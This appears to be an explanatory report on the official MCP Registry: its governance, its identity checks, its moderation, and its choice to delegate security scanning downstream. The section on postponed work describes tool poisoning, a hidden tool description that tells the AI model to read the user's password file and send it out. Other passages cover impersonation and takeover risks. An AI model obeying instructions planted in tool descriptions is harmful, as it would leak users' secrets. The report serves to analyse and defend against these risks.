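# The Official MCP Registry and the Decision Not to Vet Servers Centrally

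## What the registry is and how it divides the work

The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue of MCP servers, the programs that give AI applications tools and data. A small working group of contributors from several companies runs it, and it opened in preview on 8 September 2025. The group checks that publishers control the names they publish under. It leaves safety checks of a server's code and behaviour to the services that store the code and to the downstream catalogues that copy the registry's entries.

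MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. MCP servers provide those tools and data. One might look up weather forecasts, while another might send email or query a company's database. Some servers run on the user's machine, and others run remotely and respond over the internet. The AI program that connects to them, such as a chat app or code editor, is called the host application. Once connected, a server sends a name and description for each of its tools, which the AI model reads when deciding what to do. A malicious or carelessly built server can therefore do damage through both the code it runs and the text it gives the model.

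The standard spread fast. In December 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project counted 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits. By then, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editors Cursor and Visual Studio Code could connect to MCP servers.

### From scattered lists to one catalogue

In early 2025 there was no standard place to find these servers. Developers of host applications scraped README files (the introductory pages of code repositories), mirrored volunteer-kept lists, or wrote a fixed list into their products, according to *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry* (Gooding, 2025). Several teams did the same work, their data disagreed, and they missed servers. Publishers also had no standard place to list their servers. "People don't know how to find MCP servers or where to publish them," Anthropic's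 Mahesh Murag told a conference audience that March.

In February 2025, MCP's creators, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, asked two outside teams to help build a central registry, according to the Model Context Protocol project's launch post. One was PulseMCP, which runs a directory of MCP servers, and the other was the team behind Goose, an AI agent from the payments company Block. Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP led the early effort with Alex Hancock of Block. Toby Padilla, head of MCP at GitHub, soon joined them, and Adam Jones of Anthropic joined later and drove the project towards launch. Antanavicius announced the plan in early May 2025, with a list of 16 contributors from at least nine companies.

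The September release was a preview, with no warranty and no promise to preserve the data. On 24 October 2025 the maintainers froze the registry's interface, the set of requests through which other programs read it, at version 0.1. In the project description, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry* (2025), they promised no breaking changes for "the next month or more" so that other developers could build on it. According to the Model Context Protocol registry group's meeting notes, they had agreed eleven days earlier that they could still add things during the freeze so long as existing uses kept working.

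At that same meeting they discussed what a full release would take, including a service guarantee, perhaps with a foundation paying for people on call, and at least one major host application using the registry in production. No release date followed. The Model Context Protocol documentation still carried the preview warning in October 2026, and in late November the working group's Model Context Protocol page still listed a finished version 1 of the interface among its goals. The catalogue grew even so, and on 5 December 2026 AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* counted 78,140 listings after removing duplicates, nearly all of them from the official registry.

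### Who decides now

On 9 December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded. According to the Model Context Protocol project's announcement, the foundation's governing board decides on budgets, membership and new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction. The people who made decisions about MCP before the donation continued to make them afterwards.

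Those people form three tiers. Maintainers each look after one area, such as a software library, the documentation or a working group. Six core maintainers steer the specification and the project as a whole. Above them are two lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that Delimarsky had joined Soria Parra in the role that April. Under the current MCP governance rules, core maintainers can overturn a maintainer's decision by majority vote, and lead maintainers can veto anyone's decision. Seats belong to individuals, and none is reserved for a company.

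"Steering group" means all three tiers together, including people who maintain only a programming library. The name suggests a small board, as does GitHub's (2025) reference to working with a "steering committee" on the official registry. For questions about the registry, the relevant bodies are the registry working group and, above it, the core and lead maintainers.

The working group's powers date from Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* of 8 April 2026. Under the charter, Antanavicius is co-lead with Radoslav Dimitrov of the software company Stacklok. The group has two other active members, from the companies TeamSpark and Ravenmail, and holds a half-hour working session each week. Jones and Padilla, the maintainers from Anthropic and GitHub, are now emeritus members. The two largest companies behind the launch therefore have no active members in the group, although Anthropic employees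 still hold more senior posts in the project.

The group settles technical design within its scope by consensus, but it needs the core maintainers' approval to widen that scope. The scope covers the registry service, its interface, the format of its entries, proof of identity, and moderation tools. It excludes hosting or running server code, and ranking servers or choosing between them for users. Security scanning is on neither list. A proposal to scan every listed server centrally would probably count as an expansion, because the group would have to fetch and analyse code that it now only points to. If so, the group's four members could not adopt it without the core maintainers' approval.

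### One server's route to a user

The registry is a metaregistry, which means it stores descriptions of servers and pointers to their code, but not the code itself. Suppose a developer, Alice, has written a small server that fetches weather forecasts.

She first uploads her code to a package registry, a service that stores software for others to install. She uses npm, the usual one for JavaScript, and names the package weather-mcp. npm can then examine the code, as can anyone who downloads it. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say in their documentation that they rely on npm and similar registries to run their own security scans. But the working group has no authority over npm, does not specify what a scan should look for, and does not require a clean result for a listing.

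Next she describes the server in a file called server.json. Shortened, hers looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "io.github.alice/weather",
  "description": "Weather forecasts by city",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "weather-mcp",
      "version": "1.2.0",
      "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The part of the name before the slash is the namespace, and it ties the entry to her GitHub account. The packages block specifies where a host application can get the code. The value "stdio" means the server runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages with the host application there.

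The file contains no tool definitions, the names and descriptions that the AI model will read, so anyone who reviews only Alice's entry will miss problems in them. The maintainers considered adding them in October 2025, but the Model Context Protocol notes record doubt that a fixed list would be a proper security solution and more interest in using it for search. In the project's 2026 roadmap, the maintainers still called it a gap that a registry has no standard way to learn what a remote server does without connecting to it.

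Alice then logs in with GitHub and submits the file through the registry's publishing tool. The registry confirms that she controls the namespace, checks the entry's format and publishes it. The maintainers could download weather-mcp and read it, as anyone could, but they have not committed to doing so. They can remove an entry if someone reports it as malicious. Once published, the description of version 1.2.0 stays fixed apart from a status field. If Alice changes her code, she publishes version 1.2.1 with a new file, and a review of 1.2.0 does not cover the new version.

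If Alice had run the server on her own computers and offered it over the internet, she might not have published a package. The registry accepts remote servers and closed-source ones as long as the public can reach them. npm is not involved in delivering a remote server. Outsiders can test how the server behaves but may never see its code, and Alice can change that code at any time without updating her registry entry.

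The next stop is a subregistry, a downstream catalogue that copies the official data and serves it through the same interface. In Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators*, the maintainers ask such catalogues to fetch new data at regular intervals, for instance once an hour, and to keep their own copy, because the official registry does not guarantee that it will be online. A subregistry can ask for only those entries that have changed since a given time. It can then filter them, rank them, or install weather-mcp in a sealed test environment and watch what it does. If it scans the server, it can attach the result in a field called _meta, under a key that identifies the subregistry:

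```json
"_meta": {
  "com.example.subregistry/custom": {
    "security_scan": {
      "last_scanned": "2026-11-20T12:00:00Z",
      "vulnerabilities_found": 0
    }
  }
}
```

Each subregistry decides what goes in that block. One may report a zero after a program compares the package's dependencies with a list of known flaws, and another may report a zero after an engineer reads the code. A host application that draws on both cannot tell from the number alone which kind of check was done.

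Subregistries have no duty to scan, either. The maintainers wrote only that downstream catalogues "can implement additional security checks". Following removals is also optional. When the maintainers mark an entry as deleted, usually for spam, malware or illegal content, they advise subregistries to keep the status up to date and suggest that they may prefer to drop the entry. A subregistry that copies the registry once an hour can go on offering a deleted server for most of an hour, and one that ignores the status field can offer it indefinitely.

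Existing subregistries vary in what they add. Anthropic runs one, and its *MCP Subregistry Server* lists approved collections, internal servers and security audits as things a subregistry may offer. The _meta field in its sample entry, however, contains only the official registry's status and dates, with no scan result. GitHub was more selective, opening its own catalogue with a hand-picked set of servers eight days after the official preview.

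Finally, the host application shows Alice's server to a user, who installs it directly from npm without the code passing through either catalogue. The host's maker could test the server before offering it, and the user's employer could require a review. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) describes one way to enforce an employer's decision. An administrator enters the address of a chosen registry, and an allowlist policy then limits which servers employees can use in the editor. The protection this gives depends on how the administrator drew up the list. The registry's rules do not require the host's maker or the employer to check anything, so weather-mcp can get from Alice to a user without anyone outside npm having examined it.

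### Who the registry is for

The early plans put fewer intermediaries between the registry and the user. In March 2025, Murag gave the example of an agent that starts with no knowledge of the server for Grafana, a monitoring tool. When a user asks for something that needs the server, the agent searches the registry, finds the official server, installs it and does the job. In an early, undated FAQ, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry FAQ*, the maintainers listed client applications such as Claude Desktop among the registry's direct users, alongside the catalogues that aggregate servers. Only individual people were expected to use those applications and catalogues instead of the registry itself.

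The maintainers later divided the work differently. In the Model Context Protocol documentation, they state that host applications are not meant to read the official registry directly and should use downstream registries. According to the meeting notes for 5 November 2025, the group could avoid taking on too much by making clear that its audience was publishers, "not agentic consumers trying to find MCP servers to use". In May, Padilla had already compared the project to MusicBrainz, a volunteer database of music recordings that other products draw on, and had called it "not so much of an end destination itself".

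The change matters a good deal for safety. If host applications read the official registry directly, the only outside check on Alice's code before it reaches a user is whatever npm does. With a subregistry in between, at least one more organisation could check the code. But the rule is only advice, and the official interface is open to any program without a login, so a developer can still connect a host application directly to the full, unfiltered catalogue.

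## What the registry checks and what it removes

The registry runs two automatic checks on each packaged server, both concerning the publisher's identity. It confirms that the publisher controls the account or domain in the server's name, and it looks for evidence that the publisher also controls the package. The maintainers can take down an entry after publication, but they rely largely on other people to find bad entries.

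### Proving control of a name

Alice's server is named io.github.alice/weather, so she has to prove that the GitHub account "alice" is hers. She runs the login command in the registry's publishing tool, which prints a link and a short code. She opens the link, signs in to GitHub and types the code. GitHub confirms to the registry which account she used, and the registry then lets her publish servers under any name that starts with io.github.alice/, but not under a name like io.github.bob/weather.

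Alice can also automate this with GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts on GitHub's machines. The service can issue a signed token that identifies the owner of the repository where the script runs, and the registry accepts that token in place of a login. According to the Model Context Protocol project's publishing instructions, she does not have to store a secret for this.

The registry now lets only the owners of a GitHub organisation, a company's shared account, publish under its name. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, any member could previously publish a server in the company's name or overwrite an existing one. Because the interactive login cannot currently check which organisations a user owns, owners have to publish through GitHub Actions or with a personal access token, a kind of password for programs.

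Now suppose Alice's employer owns example.com and wants to offer the server as com.example/weather, with the domain written backwards. Alice generates a private key, which she keeps, and a matching public key, which she adds to the domain's DNS records. Only someone who administers example.com can change those records. When she logs in, the publishing tool signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key in the DNS record. If the signature is valid, she can publish under com.example and, according to the Model Context Protocol project's code page, under the names of its subdomains too. She could instead put the public key in a file at a fixed address on the company's website, but then she could publish only under com.example, not under its subdomains.

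The registry tries every valid key it finds in a domain's DNS records, so an employee who leaves with a private key can keep publishing as com.example until the company deletes the matching record.

### Proving control of the package

If the registry checked only the name, Alice could publish io.github.alice/weather and point it to a package that somebody else wrote. The second check is meant to prevent such impersonation, according to Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official publishing rules. The registry accepts packages only from a list of public package registries, and for most package types, it checks that the published package contains the server's name.

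Alice therefore adds the line `"mcpName": "io.github.alice/weather"` to the settings file of weather-mcp and uploads the package to npm again. Only someone with publishing rights to weather-mcp can do this. If a stranger, Mallory, lists io.github.mallory/weather and points it to Alice's package, the names do not match, so the registry rejects the entry.

The place for the name depends on the package type, as Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* sets out:

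| Package type | Where the server's name must appear |
|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | The `mcpName` field in package.json |
| PyPI (Python) | The README, where a hidden comment is enough |
| NuGet (.NET) | The README, where a hidden comment is enough |
| Cargo (Rust) | The README, in visible text |
| Container image | A label, `io.modelcontextprotocol.server.name` |
| MCPB bundle | Nowhere |

An MCPB bundle is a single file containing a ready-to-run server. The publisher hosts the file on GitHub or GitLab and must give the registry its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and a web address containing the letters "mcp". The registry records the hash but does not validate it. The maintainers leave that to the host application, which compares the hash with the downloaded file before installing it.

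The hash comparison can reveal that someone altered the bundle after Alice published her entry, but not whose bundle it is, because anyone can download a public file and compute its hash. Under the documented rules, Mallory could list Alice's bundle under her own name.

Remote servers have no package to check, and the registry does not verify who controls their addresses. It once required a server named com.example/weather to run on example.com. In November 2025 the maintainers accepted *Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL* (2025), by the NuGet developer Joel Verhagen, which replaced this rule with a requirement for an encrypted connection. The change came in response to a request to relax a similar rule on website links.

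As a result, com.example/weather can now point to a server on any domain, and several publishers can list the same address. The Model Context Protocol guide to remote servers warns readers not to take a shared address as a sign of common ownership or endorsement. It suggests that publishers with their own domain use it in the server's name, so that users can see that the name matches the address.

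Some publishers still count on the old rule that a company's servers must run on its own domain. *The MCP Registry* (Lebedel, 2026), a post on the software company StackOne's blog, repeated the rule about nine months after the change and concluded that nobody could publish a com.stackone server that pointed elsewhere. Outsiders still cannot use that name, because they do not control stackone.com, but anyone with StackOne's publishing key could point the entry at any domain.

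### Two flaws in the checks

In May 2026, security databases published two flaws in the software behind these checks.

CVE-2026-44428 weakened the automated GitHub identity check because the software did not tie GitHub's token to one installation of the registry. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026), someone who controlled another installation could have gained permission to publish under a victim's GitHub name. GitLab rates the severity 4.7 out of 10 (medium), while OSV's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists it as 2.1 (low) under a newer version of the same scoring system. Version 1.7.6 of the registry software fixed the flaw.

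A container image's label is the registry's only proof of ownership, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026), from the US government's vulnerability database. Because of a bug, CVE-2026-45781, the registry skipped the label check in one error condition and accepted the entry anyway, so a publisher could have attached their own server name to an image they did not control. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) lists the severity as 3.5, or low, and version 1.7.9 fixed the bug.

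Neither GitLab nor NVD mentions any misuse. The scores reflect a limited effect on data integrity and none on confidentiality. That seems fair for the registry's own records, but a user who installed a falsely attributed server could lose much more.

### Names that look alike

Even when both checks work, they show only who published an entry. Mallory can buy exampel.com, prove that she controls it, and publish com.exampel/weather with a package of her own. Neither check involves reading her code. The maintainers write in the Model Context Protocol documentation that the system ensures that "servers come from their claimed sources", which would also be true of Mallory's server. Someone who had broken into Alice's GitHub account would also be verified as Alice.

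The security company UpGuard (2026) looked for signs that such names could fool people. It collected 18,000 settings files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from public GitHub repositories. These files list the MCP servers the agent can use, and UpGuard found some server names spelled in more than one way. Most variants differed only in capitalization, but some had typos that an impersonator could exploit. This is decent evidence that people mistype server names, but it does not show that a typo ever led anyone to the wrong server.

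UpGuard then studied four catalogues: the official registry, GitHub's, and the independent Smithery and MCP.so. It took 43 brand keywords, such as "GitHub" and "Tableau", from verified servers and searched for them among the unverified ones. For every official brand server, it found between 3 and 15 unverified servers using the same brand name. These lookalikes made up 10–16% of all servers across the catalogues, and the official registry had the fewest.

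The 10–16% figure shows how hard it can be to pick out a company's own server by brand name alone, but it does not measure the rate of impersonation. A volunteer who writes an honest connector for Tableau will naturally put "Tableau" in its name, and UpGuard, which sells a service for detecting impersonation, accepts that much of this is ordinary sharing. UpGuard did not report testing whether the matching servers were malicious.

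The official registry's low count may also be out of date. UpGuard put the registry's size at about 1,000 servers in April 2026, but Lebedel paged through its interface on 20 August and counted just over 23,700. Either the registry grew extremely fast or UpGuard's figure left out most of its servers.

Namespaces help here, since only someone who controls hubspot.com can publish as com.hubspot. But they help only if the host application displays the full name and the user knows which domain belongs to HubSpot. UpGuard criticised the official registry for having no separate "verified" mark that an average user would recognise.

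### Safeguards in the early plans

The Model Context Protocol maintainers described three further identity safeguards in their early FAQ. None appears in the list of changes for the registry's first release or in the current documentation of its checks, so the registry probably never used them.

The first was automatic blocking of names that differ from an existing one by only a few characters (a small "edit distance"). The FAQ listed this as either in place or coming soon. Such a check might well have stopped com.exampel/weather. The first release did let the maintainers block a namespace, but that helps only once they know its owner is a problem.

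Another plan was to re-check domains every day. If a domain's proof disappeared, the registry would block new publications and attach warnings to the old ones. Instead, the registry checks the proof when a publisher logs in. If example.com gets a new owner, the old entries stay up without a warning, and the new owner can prove control of the domain and publish the next version of com.example/weather. A daily check would not have stopped a new owner with valid proof, but it could have warned users that the old proof had disappeared.

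The last safeguard was meant to detect when a source code repository had been replaced. GitHub gives each repository an ID that stays the same if the owner renames it. If the owner deletes the repository and someone else creates one at the same address, the new one gets a different ID. Model Context Protocol's *Repository References in server.json* proposed using the ID to detect such replacements, and the maintainers wrote in the FAQ that they planned daily checks for transfers. Before the first release, they dropped the requirement to include an ID.

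The registry implemented the publishing limit that the FAQ listed as a defence against spam. Model Context Protocol's *Admin Operations*, a guide for the registry's administrators, gives the default as ten publications per user in any 24 hours. Administrators can change the number or exempt particular users. The maintainers still list stricter limits, AI-based spam detection and community reporting tools as under consideration.

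### What the maintainers take down

The Model Context Protocol moderation policy is permissive by design. The maintainers remove:

- illegal content, in which they include obscene material, copyright violations and hacking tools
- malware, whatever the publisher's intentions
- spam, such as one server submitted many times under different names, or a server that only returns marketing copy
- servers that do not work.

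The maintainers keep servers that are low-quality, buggy or duplicates of others, as well as servers with adult content or security vulnerabilities. If Alice's weather server has a careless mistake that lets strangers read files on the user's machine, it stays in the catalogue, but if she wrote it to steal those files, the maintainers will remove it once they find out.

The maintainers have difficulty identifying entries that should be removed. They tell readers to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" because they have little capacity for it, and they acknowledge that the catalogue may contain entries their policy forbids. Even a dead server can stay listed for a while because, as Lebedel points out, the registry does not connect to remote servers to check whether they work.

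According to the Model Context Protocol help page, anyone who finds a malicious server should first report it to the package registry that holds the code, then open a public issue on the MCP Registry's GitHub page with a title that begins "Abuse report:". A publisher who disagrees with a removal can appeal in the same place, naming the server and explaining why it does not meet the criteria for removal. The policy sets no deadline for a decision and does not provide for a separate reviewer.

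The rules are less clear on impersonation. In the September 2025 launch post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers named "impersonating legitimate services" as a ground for reporting a server, alongside spam and malicious code, but the moderation policy does not list it. An impostor that steals passwords would count as malware. A working server that only uses HubSpot's name to attract users is harder to classify, because the policy also protects servers that duplicate what others do. The maintainers might still remove it, but a company that complained could not cite a rule that plainly covers it.

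The launch post and the policy also describe removal differently. In the post, the maintainers wrote that they could remove bad entries "from public access". Under the policy, they normally change the entry's status to "deleted" and leave its description readable through the registry's interface. They overwrite or erase the description only in extreme cases, such as when the text itself is unlawful.

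Keeping a deleted entry readable helps downstream catalogues learn that it was deleted. In an early GitHub discussion, *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a developer who worked on NuGet assumed that a bad entry would disappear from the list. Downstream catalogues would then have to check the list often to notice, and a slow one could delay a takedown. The developer asked whether there would be a log of deletions that others could follow without fetching the whole list each time. One reply proposed keeping malicious entries and marking them, which is close to the registry's current method.

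In February 2026, the registry began leaving deleted entries out of its default list of servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which brought it closer to the wording of the launch post. A program can still request deleted entries, and it receives them automatically when it requests only recent changes, as subregistries can.

The same change let publishers mark their own servers as deleted, for example after a rebranding or when they stop supporting an old version. They can include an optional explanation of up to 500 characters. Without one, a subregistry's operators cannot tell from the word "deleted" whether the publisher retired the server or the registry's maintainers found malware in it.

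## Why the maintainers leave security review to others

The maintainers gave their reasons between May and September 2025, in a statement by Antanavicius, a list of design principles, an early FAQ and the launch post. Some of these are reasons not to review servers centrally, but others are mainly reasons not to rank them.

### The case for a small registry

The registry holds no code, so the maintainers wanted to leave code security to the services that host it. In the mid-2025 MCP Registry design principles, they wrote that distributing code through npm, PyPI, NuGet and Docker Hub removed "the need to reinvent source code security".

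Leaving security review to package registries such as npm makes practical sense. If npm removes a malicious package, nobody can install it from npm, whether they found it through the official registry or heard of it from a colleague. If the official registry's maintainers delete its entry, the package stays on npm. npm also receives each new version of Alice's weather-mcp before it is listed in the official registry, so it can catch a problem earlier.

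But this only works for packaged servers, and under the same design principles the catalogue is also meant to include remote ones. Figures in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) suggest the size of the gap. Tim Schipper, a developer, runs an index and scanner called MCP Observatory, which held 74,101 servers on 6 September. Of these, 18,946 carried a signal from the official registry, and 5,143 were published to npm or PyPI. Even if all 5,143 were in the official registry, they would make up only about 27% of the official entries he found. The rest would be remote servers or come from other sources, such as container images, though his software may also have missed some packages.

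The maintainers also doubted that they could keep up with the work. In the design principles, they resolved to avoid features that need "constant human intervention or moderation" and to treat a day's outage as acceptable. In the early Model Context Protocol FAQ, they described a volunteer project with no formal on-call duty. Whether foundation money would pay for on-call staff was still undecided on 22 October 2025. The Model Context Protocol charter of April 2026 set a target of 99.9% uptime, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year, but six of its seven work items, including the one on uptime, had no named person in charge.

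Such a group could not realistically read every release. Schipper counted an average of 3,657 releases a day across his whole index in the month to 6 September 2026. If the official registry received a twentieth of that, each of the working group's four active members would have to read about 45 a day. A program could scan that many, but somebody would still have to check its alerts.

Neutrality was another concern. The design principles rule out "ranking, curation, or quality judgments" and preferential treatment for any organisation. The maintainers left even categories to downstream catalogues, partly to avoid "subjective decisions", according to the FAQ. If a registry run partly by GitHub and Anthropic employees gave a competitor's server a low score, the competitor would have reason to complain, even if the score was fair.

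In the Model Context Protocol launch post, the maintainers wrote that users have different needs, so each marketplace should choose servers for its own users "in opinionated ways". They expected companies with strict security requirements to run private subregistries. No single central rating would suit everyone, because a programmer may want a server that can run any command on a computer, while a bank may want to keep that server off every employee's machine.

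These are good arguments against ranking servers, but they're weaker against looking for malware. The registry could run the same test on every entry without favouring anyone, and neither the programmer nor the bank wants a server that steals passwords. The maintainers accept this in part, since they already remove malware when they learn of it.

MCP maintainers outside the working group also think several systems should share responsibility for security. At a panel in New York in April 2026, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft said that "no one protocol is going to solve all security challenges". According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), the panellists described a wider setup that could include gateways, policy systems, registries and identity controls. However, they were discussing the protocol and did not settle which of these should examine a server's code.

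Finally, the maintainers wrote in the launch post that it was important "not to take away from existing registries" built by companies and the community. There is also a security argument for this, which they did not make there. If several registries review servers independently, a mistake by one need not affect users of the others, whereas a mistaken official approval could affect users of all of them.

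### The maintainers' employers

Several maintainers work for companies that run downstream catalogues or sell related products. The early FAQ listed Antanavicius's PulseMCP as one of the aggregators that would use the registry's data. Dimitrov's employer, Stacklok, makes ToolHive, a tool for running MCP servers. In September 2025 the working group was tracking PulseMCP's and ToolHive's progress in connecting to the registry preview.

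GitHub and Anthropic, which employ the two emeritus members, also each run a catalogue. GitHub owns npm too, one of the services the maintainers delegate code scanning to. Padilla was open about GitHub's interest from the start. In May 2025, Gooding quoted him as saying that GitHub looked forward to building with the registry and that other services could "create value add on top".

The maintainers' employers gain from a free central catalogue that leaves them room to add their own reviews and rankings, so the people who decided how much the official registry would do had an interest in the outcome. The project's documents don't show that this influenced the decision, and the maintainers' stated reasons would also make sense for a volunteer group with nothing to sell. The launch post and the charter both disclose who employs the maintainers.

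### What they ruled out and what they postponed

From the beginning, the maintainers ruled out judging quality. In the FAQ they called it "explicitly out of scope" and left it to host applications, aggregators and outside reviewers. A later copy of the Model Context Protocol charter still excludes ranking.

The maintainers only postponed security scanning. In May 2025, Antanavicius acknowledged that a central registry had some opportunity to improve security across MCP, but wrote that the group was starting by "deferring opportunities like source code scanning, tool poisoning countermeasures, etc. to post-MVP iterations". An MVP, or "minimum viable product", is the first usable release.

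Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the AI model in a tool definition. An attacker could publish a weather server and use its description to instruct the model to read the user's password file before each forecast and send the contents along with the city's name. The user might never see that text, and a scanner that checks only for code flaws could miss it.

In the FAQ, the maintainers wrote that "future iterations" might include vulnerability scanning and dependency analysis, which examines the other software a package relies on. They gave no date.

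The working group came closest to security review in October 2025, when it considered listing each server's tools. Members doubted that this would fully solve the security problem. A publisher could list harmless tools and have the server send different ones to the model. On 6 October the group planned to try the idea in an optional field that publishers would fill in themselves. Security was on the agenda on 22 October, but the only recorded actions were for Dimitrov to contact someone at Docker and for Jones to get a paid Docker account if needed.

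On 5 November, the group worried about taking on too much when discussing two other ideas, a website for browsing the registry and an MCP server for searching it. That worry does not show that the group considered central scanning and rejected it.

None of the seven work items in the April 2026 charter is about scanning. The closest is an effort to align server.json with Server Cards, a separate format for describing a server. Server Cards may later cover a server's tools, which would give reviewers more to read, but they would still have to check it against what the server actually sends. In the current Model Context Protocol documentation, the maintainers present the delegation of scanning as settled. The future measures they list there are all against spam and no longer include the vulnerability scanning mentioned in the FAQ.

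Some related work has begun elsewhere in the MCP project. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, dated 13 June 2026, set up an interest group led by Delimarsky and Paul Carleton, both of Anthropic. The group's agenda included whether protection against tampered packages belongs in the protocol, the registry or a separate standard, and what should happen when a server changes its tools after someone has approved it. Both questions were open, and nobody had taken charge of either.

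In a later version of its charter, the Model Context Protocol security group describes itself as a first stop that passes work on to whichever group owns it. It can advise the registry's maintainers about threats, but they remain responsible for running and securing the registry. The group also had a draft proposal called Attested Tool-Server Admission, part of an area of work on how a host application could confirm that a server is what it claims to be before using it, for example through signed statements. So the project is discussing parts of the problem that Antanavicius postponed, but its published plans do not include a scanner for the registry.

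### How much a central scanner could tell users

The maintainers did not argue in 2025 that scanners were too unreliable to use. The best evidence for that argument came in July 2026, when Chen, An and colleagues tested existing scanners on MCPZoo, a collection of servers, in *Rethinking MCP Security*.

Many MCP servers exist only as code in a repository, and getting one to run can take a lot of manual work. The researchers had a team of AI agents work out what software each server needed, try to build it, and repair whatever failed. They then confirmed that the servers worked by exchanging real MCP messages with them. Of the 64,611 unique servers in the collection, more than 37,288 ran well enough for live testing. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *MCPZoo*, an earlier description of the collection, that they had gathered servers from multiple public sources, so the results describe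 MCP servers in general rather than the official registry.

Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. The researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were correct. The scanners also gave conflicting results.

If the official registry had blocked every server that such scanners flagged, it would have lost about 97% of its servers. If it had shown the warnings instead, nearly every server would have carried one, so users would have learned little from them. This is strong evidence against attaching these scanners' raw output to official entries.

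Most of the flagged servers may still have been unsafe, because the error rate is for alerts and one server can have several. If a server has three alerts, each with an independent 50% chance of being right, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one is right. The share of correct alerts also doesn't measure how many dangerous servers the scanners missed. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that the scanner mcp-scan detected only 4 of 120 malicious servers built for testing.

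*Hunt Them All*, from the security company Trend Micro, also found large disagreements. The company's researchers used an AI agent built on Google's Gemini to look for vulnerabilities in 19,000 open-source MCP repositories. It flagged 17,558, and a second agent on the same model kept just over 15,000 of them. The researchers gave a random 2,287 to an agent built on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted only 438, or 19%.

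Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest-risk band, far from the 96.89% the MCPZoo team got from existing scanners. More than half of his scanner's 45,525 safety findings come from a single code pattern of the lowest severity. He still thinks scanners are worth running, but for choosing what a person should look at.

Better checks may be possible. Three days after the MCPZoo study, some of the same researchers released a scanner that tests how a server behaves. *FlowGuard* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a string in the code that looks like a password may only be a placeholder, so the scanner sends test requests to the running server and checks whether an attack works. The researchers tried it on 1,880 cases and measured F1, which combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of real problems found and has a maximum of 1. FlowGuard scored 0.879 at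 finding servers that can be tricked into running an attacker's commands and 0.942 at finding unsafe access to files.

Even with results that good, people would still have to review the servers a scanner flags. If 100 of 10,000 listed servers were malicious, and a scanner caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones, it would flag 90 malicious servers and 495 harmless ones. Somebody would have to check all 585 to find the roughly 15% that were malicious.

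The working group would also have to run the servers, which its charter rules out unless the core maintainers agree to widen its scope.

The MCPZoo study did not test whether human reviewers would do better or whether a narrower central check would work. For example, the registry could compare each listed package with published lists of known malware, which would involve much less guesswork than judging unfamiliar code. The study also did not compare central scanning with scanning by subregistries. A subregistry that runs the same scanners will get the same false alarms, so delegating scanning improves results only if someone downstream uses better tools or pays people to check the alerts.

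## The case against the choice and the evidence on it

Critics point out that an installed server runs with access to the user's passwords, files and network. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, argues that the registry distributes thousands of such programs without most of the safeguards that older package registries built up over a decade, such as signed releases and automated malware review. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, call MCP registries "honest-but-flawed" because their operators mean no harm but check so little that an attacker can get a server listed and wait for people to install it.

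The overall objection is that each party can hold another responsible for vetting servers. The maintainers can say that vetting is the job of npm and the subregistries, which have no duty to the maintainers, and the user may install a program that nobody has read. This division of work is defensible only if someone downstream does review servers and has enough information to do so, and if users understand that an official listing is not an approval.

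### Who reviews servers downstream

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six catalogues in June and July 2025, about two months before the official registry opened. Their results show the state of the catalogues that the maintainers were about to rely on, but they can't show how well the registry's own checks work.

Four of the six, mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and PulseMCP, mostly link to code on GitHub. Li and Gao found that 1,379 of these links were dead. In 212 cases, the developer's GitHub account no longer existed, so anyone could register its name and put a new server at the address the catalogue still listed. In another 304 cases, the developer had renamed the account. GitHub forwards visitors from the old address only until somebody else claims the old name and recreates the repository.

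In total, 516 listings were open to takeover, about 1% of the 52,539 in the four catalogues, though some servers may appear in more than one catalogue. Li and Gao showed that the takeovers were possible but did not show that anyone had carried one out.

Only two of the 516 were on PulseMCP, the directory run by the registry working group's co-lead, so a directory can evidently maintain its links. But a scan of the servers' code flagged 157 vulnerable servers there, about 4.2% by the study's way of counting. That is close to the 4.4% on mcp.so, which had the most listings open to takeover.

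The official registry may also let strangers take over abandoned account names. Its login ties a namespace to a GitHub account name, so if a developer named Alice abandoned hers, a stranger who registered it could probably publish a new version of io.github.alice/weather, but would not gain control of her existing npm package.

OX Security, which sells security products, reported in April 2026 that it had submitted a trial malicious server to 11 marketplaces and that 9 accepted it (*Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*). The company writes in *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* that only GitHub's managed registry blocked the entry, but it doesn't explain what happened at the remaining marketplace.

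OX does not name the 11 in either summary, so the summaries do not show whether the official registry was among them. The registry would probably have accepted the server, since neither of its automatic checks involves reading code.

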